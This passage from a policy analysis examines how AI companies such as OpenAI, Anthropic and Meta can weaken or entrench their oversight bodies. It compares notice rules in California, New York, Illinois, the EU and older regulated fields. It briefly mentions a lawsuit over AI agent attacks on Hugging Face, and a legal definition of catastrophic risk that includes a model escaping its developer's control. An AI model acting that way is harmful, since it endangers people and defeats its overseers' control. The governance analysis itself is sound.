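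OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered these assessments point by point, but it has replied to Bonta, who sued the nonprofit and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with his office and that every major AI lab faced the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The MOU requires senior PBC staff to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and OpenAI to give it "timely information" about its operations. If his subpoenas produced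 as little as he alleges, his office probably isn't learning much from those meetings.

Some critics doubt that any such structure can work. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission, whatever their legal form. The two delays that Kolter described are evidence against the claim that they always do so, unless the delays cost OpenAI very little money.

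A stock-market listing could test the agreement more severely. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing alone doesn't trigger the 21-day rule, but the PBC might need the nonprofit's approval to create new voting shares, and the nonprofit would have to notify both attorneys general before agreeing to weaken its Class N rights. If new investors objected to the SSC's power over releases, the attorney general would have to rely on paragraphs 9 and 11. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

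## How can a company bind itself not to weaken its own oversight?

OpenAI accepted its notice duties because two attorneys general had power over it as a charity. A company that has never been a charity can still bind itself by placing an oversight body, or the rule for changing it, in a document that its managers can't amend alone. This is called entrenchment, and how much it protects depends on who can amend the document, especially the clause that sets the amendment procedure.

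### The purpose of a public benefit corporation

The purpose in a PBC's charter is a simple example. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. When Delaware, Anthropic's home state, created the PBC in 2013, a PBC could change or drop its purpose only if the holders of two-thirds of its shares agreed. The state repealed that threshold in 2020 to make PBCs more attractive to companies. The ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies: the board proposes the change, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. A company may write a higher threshold into its own charter, and under Delaware law only the same higher vote can then remove that clause.

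The lower threshold matters at Anthropic because its founders are to hold 50.1% of the votes after the stock-market listing. Unless the charter sets a higher threshold, they could approve a new purpose without any other shareholder's vote, though the board would still have to propose it. Under the old two-thirds rule, they would have needed another 16.6 percentage points, which is a third of the votes that other shareholders hold.

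A private company can do all this in a day. The directors and the largest shareholders sign written consents, and the company files the new text with the state. Anyone can then order a copy, but they have to think to do it. Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, gave its purpose as developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) could compare the versions because Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, had obtained the charters from Delaware and shared them online. The new wording isn't obviously weaker, but the public could have missed a weaker one just as easily.

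Listing on a stock exchange makes it harder for a company to amend its charter quietly. American securities rules require a listed company to send shareholders a public statement before they vote on a charter amendment. If a controlling shareholder approves the amendment in writing instead, the company must send the statement at least 20 days before the change takes effect. This amounts to advance notice with a standstill period, although the rules exist to protect investors and don't apply to changes that don't amend the charter.

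### How Anthropic's trust works

Public benefit corporation (PBC) law allows directors to weigh the public benefit, but it gives the public no way to dismiss directors who don't. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to fill that gap. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, calls it the company's main innovation on the basic PBC form.

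Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the original design. After a funding round in 2023, the company amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the Trust could hold. The shares gave the Trust the right to elect and remove more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and in any case a majority within four years. The five trustees have no financial stake in the company.

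Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Anthropic announced a new trustee in January 2026, it said that the existing trustees choose "in consultation with Anthropic". Managers therefore can't fill the Trust with allies on their own, but outsiders have no vote either.

According to loops, Anthropic must also give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of most of the company's shares. The public doesn't receive these notices. The trustees can act on them because they can replace directors who ignore their objections.

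### Who can change or end the Trust?

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with Anthropic's board or with the other shareholders. Under the third, a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected that with more experience it would need fewer corrections, and that the stakes would be higher.

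Anthropic didn't say how large the supermajorities were. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody could assess the failsafe without those figures, and that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to use it. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, ailabwatch later reported finding the thresholds in a copy of the charter. But loops found no provision for overriding the Trust in the version that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, and concluded that any such provision must be in the private trust agreement. If both readings are right, the rule for ending the Trust has moved from the charter, which anyone can order, to that agreement. A separate voting agreement, also private, may restrict which directors the Trust can appoint.

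The listing changes the balance again. Under the registration statement, the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes an exception for one of the seven seats. These terms differ considerably from the earlier charter.

| Board seats | Charter of September 2026 | After the listing |
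|---|---|---|
| Three | Common shareholders elect two directors and preferred shareholders elect one | Shareholders elect all three, and the founders cast 50.1% of the votes |
| Three | The Trust elects and removes them | The Trust elects and removes them |
| One | The Trust elects and removes this director | The Trust nominates the director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal |

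Under the September charter, the Trust could replace four of the seven directors, and the new majority could then dismiss the chief executive. After the listing it can replace only three without the committee's consent, and HeadTopics expects the founders to control the committee. The Trust's power helps make that possible. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of its board, and that this exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee.

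This probably required the Trust's consent, because Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights. The Trust's reasons for agreeing aren't public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told HeadTopics that the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can also overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees will vote on certain limited matters through Class E, another special class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This partly answers the worry that staff would vote for whatever raises the value of their own shares, since those with the most votes will have pledged the most shares, though they may still own many others. Amazon and Google, the investors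 that the earlier critic worried about, will hold shares without ordinary voting rights.

Both the founders' voting share and the employees' Class E shares eventually expire, and thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. In 2023 the company planned for the Trust to grow stronger as the stakes rose. Under the new arrangement, the Trust reaches full strength when enough founders leave, which could be long after Anthropic has built its most dangerous models.

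An oversight body can also fail to use the power it has. One of the four board seats that the Trust fills was empty from May 2026, when the technology executive Jay Kreps resigned, until at least early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. During those months the Trust's appointees were not a majority of the board, although nobody had amended the Trust's right to appoint one.

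If the trustees agree, Anthropic can change the arrangement as soon as the parties sign. Outsiders learned about the 2026 changes before the listing because securities law required the company to describe them to investors. A later amendment to the trust agreement that does not change the charter might not become public as quickly.

### Anthropic's rules for changing its safety policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is much easier to change. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust), so it has to ask for the Trust's opinion but doesn't have to follow it.

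These approvals have stayed much the same since the first version in September 2023, but the publication rule has weakened. In the first version and in version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic promised to update the public document before a change took effect. In version 3.4, it promises to publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date". The older rule required some notice, even if only an hour's, while the current one requires none. The amendment clause is part of the policy, so the board could loosen it by the same procedure as any other clause.

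A change log records the differences between versions, which makes a silent revision unlikely as long as Anthropic keeps its promise. Judging by the log, though, the procedure does little to slow the company down. Anthropic replaced the policy four times in the 29 months before the end of February 2026, about once every seven months. The fourth revision, version 3.0, dropped the pledge to pause. Over the next 134 days, Anthropic issued four more versions, about one every five weeks.

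The procedure also didn't stop Anthropic from narrowing a security standard just before the standard became binding on the company. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. The board approved the change, which may have made the standard more realistic. Eight days later, the company announced that it was applying the standard to a new model.

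The policy also requires the Trust to approve the choice of outside reviewers for Anthropic's reports on its models' risks, and lets the Trust ask for an extra review. The Trust's most important power concerns what the policy calls marginal risk. Anthropic might argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little to the total danger because competitors' models are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report, as GovAI also notes.

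If the Trust refuses, the chief executive could propose an amendment that removes its approval right, and the board could adopt it after hearing the trustees' objections and publish it the same day. The Trust would then have to rely on its charter power to replace directors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic plans to do this. But because the board can rewrite the document that grants the veto, the veto's strength depends on the Trust's influence over the board, which the listing reduces.

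Some changes don't require an amendment. If Anthropic's safeguards differ in practice from what its last risk report described, the policy generally lets the company wait until the next report to disclose this. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so people outside the company may not learn of a change until months after it happens.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews content decisions and isn't mainly an AI oversight body, but Meta gave it stronger formal protection than most AI companies have given their own oversight bodies. Meta committed $130 million to the trust that funds the board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back, and the trustees can spend it only on running the board.

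Changes to the charter of Meta's Oversight Board need the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees, and a majority of the board's members. Meta therefore can't abolish the board or cut its powers by resolution, and the members can't extend their powers without Meta's agreement. The bylaws, which cover working details such as deadlines, are easier to change but must not contradict the charter. A 2023 revision, for example, let the board decide urgent cases faster.

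The Oversight Board's charter sets no waiting period for amendments, but a hostile change would be slow because Meta would have to persuade the people whose positions it was trying to weaken. It would also be hard to hide, because the charter is public and board members can talk to the press. Meta could escape oversight most easily by ending its funding, but the board would continue until its money ran out, which would give everyone a long warning.

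None of this prevents Meta from bypassing the board. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without changing the charter, the trust or the board's membership. The Oversight Board complained in April that Meta had announced the policy changes hastily and without its usual procedure.

### Does entrenchment lock in mistakes?

The people who design an oversight body may make mistakes, and the harder the body is to change, the longer those mistakes last. Anthropic raised this problem itself in 2023, when it called the Trust an experiment and wrote that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Entrenchment can also protect bad overseers. If the trustees choose poor successors, ordinary investors and the public can't vote those successors out.

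Anthropic dropped its old pledge to pause after concluding that a pause by one developer alone could do more harm than good. If the charter had included the pledge and required the Trust's consent to remove it, and the trustees had disagreed with the company's reasoning, Anthropic would have had to keep a promise that it believed made the world less safe.

A standstill period wouldn't have caused that problem. Thirty days' notice from 24 February 2026 would have moved the change to 26 March. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so waiting a month would probably have done very little harm. The trustees and outside critics could have used the time to argue over details, and the company could still have made the change.

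The later revisions support the objection better. Two of them each took effect 27 days after the previous version, so with a thirty-day wait Anthropic would have finished writing each of them before the version it replaced came into force. Applying the wait only to changes that loosen the policy would reduce the burden, but people will disagree about which changes those are. Version 3.0, for example, removed the pledge and added regular risk reports, and Anthropic presented the changes together as an improvement.

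Requiring a larger majority is riskier than requiring a delay, because correcting a mistake then depends on enough voters agreeing that there was one. The effect depends heavily on who holds the votes. At Anthropic, everyone other than the founders will together have only 49.9% of the votes, so no ordinary shareholder vote will pass without the founders, whatever the threshold. A higher threshold would therefore require the founders to persuade other shareholders, but it wouldn't give the founders a new veto, because they already have one. It also wouldn't help correct a mistake that the founders wanted to keep.

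Some rigidity is also useful. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that one original aim of such policies was to create a "forcing function", in which a company's promise not to train a more capable model until certain safeguards are ready gives its staff a reason to hurry with the safeguards. That reason is weaker if staff expect the board to relax the promise when the deadline comes.

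So far, Anthropic's history gives more reason to worry about protections that are too easy to remove. The company has revised its safety policy eight times in under three years, and it reduced the Trust's control over the board at a stage when, by its own 2023 theory, such changes should have been getting harder. Some of those revisions may well have been good, but none of the protections described here seems to have stopped Anthropic from making a change it wanted.

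## What do AI laws require when a company changes its governance?

The frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois all require a company to publish material changes to its frontier AI framework within 30 days, but none requires it to have a safety committee or an ethics board. A company therefore has to publish a change to an oversight body only if its framework describes that body, and it can do so after making the change.

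### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

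Such a company must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testing and "internal governance practices to ensure implementation". The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the act sets no minimum level of detail. A company could name its committees and list their powers, but it would probably also comply if it wrote only that senior leaders review safety matters.

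If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define the term, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. A change to an oversight body reaches the public through this rule only if:

- the company is a large frontier developer;
- its framework describes the body or its mandate;
- the change makes that description wrong, so the company has to modify the framework;
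- the modification is material.

Suppose a framework states that a board committee can halt the release of any model. If the board reduces that power to a right to comment, the company has to rewrite that statement and would struggle to argue that the change is immaterial. But if the framework states only that "senior governance bodies" review releases, the board can take away the same power without making the statement false, so the company has nothing to publish.

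Existing frameworks contain both kinds of sentence. Google DeepMind's refers to an "appropriate governance function", which would not need rewording after almost any reorganisation of its councils. OpenAI's framework for legal compliance places the SSC at the OpenAI Foundation, so the company would have to change the text if it moved the committee to the PBC's board.

The framework also only has to cover catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Bias, privacy and surveillance fall outside this definition, so the rule would not have covered Google's advisory council,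 the DeepMind Health reviewers or Twitter's algorithm researchers, even if it had existed when those bodies closed.

SB 53 is more effective when company leaders bypass a committee. If a company's framework promises that a committee will review every release, and the company releases a model without consulting it, the company has violated its own framework. California's attorney general can seek a penalty for that even if the company hasn't amended any document.

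A company could use the same duty to bind itself to advance notice. It must explain in its framework how it updates the document, so it could promise there to publish every change 30 days before the change takes effect. Ignoring that promise would break the law, and deleting it would itself be a change that required 30 days' notice. In its framework, OpenAI promises no more than SB 53 already requires.

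### Do the 30 days run before or after the change?

SB 53 requires a company to disclose changes to its framework after making them, with no standstill period before they take effect. The duty arises when a company "makes" a modification, whereas a developer must publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. The legislature could have required the same timing for framework changes but did not.

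The act is less clear about when the 30 days start. Suppose a board votes on 1 March to weaken a committee from 1 April. If the modification counts as made when the board votes, the company must publish it by 31 March, one day before it takes effect. If it counts as made when the new text takes effect, the company has until 1 May. The first reading happens to give the public a day's advance notice in this example, but a board could avoid that by voting on the day the change takes effect.

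The company can probably wait the full 30 days to publish. SB 53 also requires it to publish the framework that applies to its models, and following an unpublished text for four weeks would seem to break that duty. But requiring earlier publication would make the 30-day allowance pointless, and courts usually avoid readings that leave a clause without effect.

During those weeks, SB 53 still forbids the company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or complies with its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the board removed the committee's power on 1 March and a spokesperson told a journalist on 15 March that the committee could halt any release, the company might have broken this rule. Declining to comment would carry less risk.

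For OpenAI, this rule overlaps with the California MOU. If the company narrowed the SSC's authority, it would have to tell the attorney general beforehand. If its framework had described that authority, it would also have to tell the public within 30 days after the change. The attorney general might therefore be able to object in private while the public still believed the old text applied.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold takes in more than $1 million a day. The act doesn't specify whether each day of late publication counts as a separate violation. If the whole delay counts as one violation, and the chance of discovery is one in five, as in the earlier hypothetical, the expected penalty is at most $200,000. The possibility of public embarrassment might deter a company from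 hiding a change it badly wants to make, but a penalty of that size is unlikely to.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates needed to the act's definitions of frontier models and developers, but it isn't required to review the term "material modification."

### New York asks for more detail

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds, ten subjects and 30-day rule as SB 53.

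Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that the two laws require as identical, but their wording differs. California's law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A sentence about unnamed "senior governance bodies" would be harder to defend as a detailed description, so New York's law may push companies to name their committees. If they publish one framework for every state, readers elsewhere will get the added detail too. New York's law isn't yet in force, so nobody knows how strictly the courts will read it.

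New York also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contact people and, if the company is private, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The company must renew the statement every two years, and earlier if the information changes materially. A private developer may therefore have to file again when an investor acquires a 5% stake, but not when it abolishes its safety committee.

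The new office could close that gap without new legislation. It decides what the statement must contain, and the act lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could ask developers to list their oversight bodies and what each one can do, and any material change to that list would then require a new filing. The office might also be able to require the filing before the change is made. A standstill period would be harder to justify under these powers, because it restricts what a company does as well as what it reports.

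New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment lowered these from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. A company that fails to file a disclosure statement, or to correct false information in it, faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first law in the country to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its 30-day rule has nearly the same wording as California's,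 so it has the same weakness.

The audit partly makes up for this. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible for carrying them out.

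An auditor could therefore discover that a committee had lost its power even if the framework never mentioned the committee. The auditor also checks whether the company complied with its framework, so it should notice if executives ignored a body they were supposed to consult under the framework. But the act doesn't require the auditor to list what has changed since the previous year, so a reader may have to compare two reports, which the company can redact to protect trade secrets or security.

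Audits are also slow to reveal changes. If a company weakened its committee in February 2028, shortly after an audit, the next report might not be ready until early 2029. The company would then have 30 days to publish it and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. By then the company might have released several models that the original committee would have questioned.

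The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which the state Senate passed before the final text, sets the same maximum penalties as New York. A company violates it by failing to have an audit, publish a required document, or follow the framework.

California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. A certified developer could use its certificate to help defend itself against injury claims. A certifier could ask a developer to report when it changes its safety committee as a condition of keeping the certificate, and the developer would have a financial reason to agree. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state.

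### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a rule about oversight bodies. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Its safety and security chapter is meant for developers of the most capable models.

The version of the code that the European Commission published in July 2025 requires a company's framework to explain how it allocates responsibility for managing severe risks. Responsibilities should be clear at every level, including the part of the board that supervises management. A company that wrote only about "senior governance bodies" would have trouble meeting that standard. Signatories should also give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Halving a safety team's budget could therefore breach the code, but no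 American state law would require the company to mention the cut.

Each update to the framework needs a change log that gives the date and explains what the company changed and why. The company must also give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the new text within five business days of confirming an update. If a company confirmed an update on Monday 1 March 2027, the AI Office would have to receive it by 8 March, while SB 53 would give the company until 31 March to publish. The AI Office might receive an update before it took effect, but the code doesn't require this, and the company doesn't need the office's approval. The public may see less than in California, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework, and only if assessing or reducing the risks requires it.

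The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can't fine a company just for departing from a voluntary code, but a signatory that quietly dismantled its risk committee would lose its easiest defence against a fine for breaching those duties.

### Can companies change what they promised the White House?

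The White House accord of September 2026 deals with oversight bodies more directly than the state laws do. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) require each signatory's board committee to ensure that the company fixes any problems its internal team and outside auditor find. Business Standard reports that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, and that the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards.

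The quoted passages don't require a company to tell anyone before it changes its committee, team or auditor, and they don't cover how a company may leave the accord. A signatory could therefore probably make such changes without giving notice or facing a penalty under the accord itself.

Abolishing the board committee would clearly depart from what the company had agreed, but other changes would be harder to criticise. The quoted passages don't give the committee the power to halt releases, so a board could remove that power and still have the committee that the accord describes. It could also replace a demanding auditor with a lenient one, as long as the new auditor was independent.

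State law gives these promises some indirect force. A company that kept telling the public about its independent committee after making the committee powerless might be misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. If the company describes the committee in its framework, it must also publish any material change to that description.

The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such a law would be a natural place for a duty to give notice of governance changes, because every covered company would have a designated board committee, and regulators could check whether its mandate had changed.

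### Could federal law override the state rules?

Congress could replace the state laws, but Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law as of 2 December 2026.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a draft statement that some state AI laws are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. Neither step repeals SB 53 or its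 counterparts, so companies still have to plan for those laws.

The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state rule requiring notice before a company weakened its safety committee would probably count as risk transparency, so the bill could block it.

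On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn this ban into a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. Advance notice protects the public better than disclosure afterwards, so a state that required it should be able to keep its rule. But the full text isn't public, and someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective". The California MOU looks safer under either version, because the bill exempts generally applicable law and the attorney general's power over OpenAI comes from charity law.

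*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which probably makes a sweeping override of state laws less likely. Congress could still override the state laws discussed here as part of a compromise. The National Governors Association wants Congress to preserve states' authority over how people use AI but would leave risks of national and international scope to Washington (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). At the panel Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad pre-emption, said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The 30-day rules all concern catastrophic risks, so Congress could override them and still leave states free to regulate deepfakes and fraud.

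California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco couldn't write its own notice rule for the AI companies based there.

The main rules compare as follows, with SB 53 as enacted in 2025 and the EU code as published that year.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Before or after the change | Outside approval | Maximum penalty |
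|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Material modification of the framework | The public | 30 days | After | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same | The public | 30 days | After | None | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, framework rule (from 2028) | Same | The public | 30 days | After | None | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation (Senate version) |
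| Illinois SB 315, audit (from 2028) | Yearly audit, whether or not anything has changed | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general | 30 days after the company receives the report | After | None | Same as the framework rule |
| EU Code of Practice | Any update to the framework | The AI Office | Five business days after the company confirms the update | Either | None | None under the code; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |
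| White House accord | None in the quoted passages | None in the quoted passages | None in the quoted passages | Not specified | None in the quoted passages | None; the accord is voluntary |

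## How do other regulated fields control changes to their watchdogs?

California's SB 53 lets an AI company change its framework and publish the new text up to 30 days later. Older regulated fields vary in whether they require advance notice or later disclosure. American listed companies report a change of auditor within days, and American research institutions report the closure of an ethics board within a month. British shareholders can't validly vote to remove an auditor without prior notice. An American nuclear plant can't weaken its quality assurance programme, the system of checks on its own work, until the regulator accepts the change or a deadline passes.

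In all these fields, the law usually also requires organisations to have a watchdog. Listed companies need an auditor, nuclear plants need a quality assurance programme, and most federally funded research on people needs approval from a review board. An organisation that removes its watchdog must therefore replace it, but an AI company can usually close its safety committee without replacing it. A rule copied from these fields would therefore protect the public less than the original does.

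| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Contents | Effect on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law, Form 8-K | New auditor, departing director, some changes to bylaws or the ethics code | The securities regulator and the public | Four business days after the event | The facts; for auditors and some directors, any disagreement | None |
| US nuclear rules, 10 CFR 50.54(a) | Reduced commitments in the quality assurance programme | The nuclear regulator | Before the change | Changed pages, reason, case for continued compliance | No effect until the regulator accepts it or 60 days pass |
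| US research rules, 45 CFR 46.505 | New chair or contact person; closure of a board | The federal health department | 90 days after a new chair or contact; 30 days after reviews end | Updated registration or a written report | None |
| UK Companies Act, sections 511 and 312 | Resolution to remove an auditor | The company, which tells the auditor and shareholders | Normally 28 days before the meeting | The proposed resolution and any reply from the auditor | The resolution is ineffective without notice |

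### Four days for listed companies

American listed companies file a Form 8-K to report important events that happen between their regular reports. The SEC's *Form 8-K* sets a general deadline of four business days after the event. If a company dismisses its auditor on Friday 4 December 2026, it must report this by Thursday 10 December. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* warns that the company can't wait to report the dismissal in its annual report, even if that report is due the same week.

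According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a company that changes auditors must disclose whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the decision. It must also disclose any adverse or qualified opinion from the past two financial years, and certain disagreements with the auditor. SEC staff read the duty as also covering the months between the end of the last financial year and the auditor's departure, so a company can't avoid disclosing a disagreement by dismissing the auditor straight after it.

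Companies report most directors' departures without giving reasons, but they must describe the dispute if a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. In 2006, Tom Perkins left Hewlett-Packard's board in a dispute over an investigation into leaks. The company reported his resignation but not his reasons. The SEC decided in 2007 that the company had to disclose the disagreement, which was about how it handled leaks and about asking another director to resign over them.

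The parallel with AI companies is close for directors. If Anthropic had been listed when Jay Kreps resigned from its board in May 2026, it would have had to report his departure within four business days and describe any such disagreement behind it. The rule would not cover a trustee leaving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because trustees aren't directors of the company.

A board can also wait for a difficult director's term to end. If it decides not to renominate the director, the company doesn't have to file a report at that point, because SEC staff don't treat the decision as a removal. If the director resigns after hearing of the decision, the company does have to file. An AI company could use the same gap by letting the terms of its safety committee's members run out.

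The SEC has settled when the disclosure period begins, which SB 53 leaves unclear. For a director's resignation, it begins when the company receives notice, even if the notice is not in writing or the company has not accepted the resignation. The law firm Sidley applies this guidance by analogy to auditors, but notes that distinguishing a decision from a discussion depends on the facts.

Form 8-K also covers amendments to the charter or bylaws that the company hasn't already described to shareholders in a statement before a vote. It covers substantive amendments to the ethics code for top executives, and waivers of it, though companies may publish these on their websites instead. If an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company doesn't act within a reasonable time, that counts as an implicit waiver, which the company must also disclose.

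A similar rule for AI companies would cover some changes that involve no amendment. If OpenAI's leaders learned that a team had released a model without a required review by the Safety Advisory Group, and took no action, they would have to disclose it. But Form 8-K has no item for changes to a board committee's charter, so a listed AI company could reduce its safety committee's veto to a right to comment without having to disclose the change under any of these items, unless the veto was in the bylaws.

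### The departing overseer's right to a statement

A company's account of why its auditor left may be self-serving, so American rules give the auditor a chance to contradict it. The company must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the account. If the auditor declines to write one, SEC staff say the company should disclose that too. A director who leaves over a disagreement has a similar right to see the company's account and respond to it, and the company must file the response.

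In Britain, an auditor can respond to a proposed removal before shareholders vote on it. Under section 511 of the Companies Act 2006, *Special notice required for resolution removing auditor from office*, a company that receives notice of a removal resolution must immediately send the auditor a copy of the notice. The auditor can reply in writing, at reasonable length, and ask the company to tell shareholders. The company must then mention the reply in its notice of the resolution and send shareholders a copy. If there is no time for that, the reply can be read out at the meeting, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*.

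Companies can't easily avoid this procedure. A resolution to remove an auditor isn't effective unless it complies with the notice rule, according to *Special notice of resolution to remove auditors* by the legal-forms company Simply-Docs. Shareholders must also vote at a general meeting, not by written resolution, according to Simply-Docs' *Shareholders’ Ordinary Resolution*. Private companies often use written resolutions because they are quick, but using one here would leave the auditor with no meeting to address.

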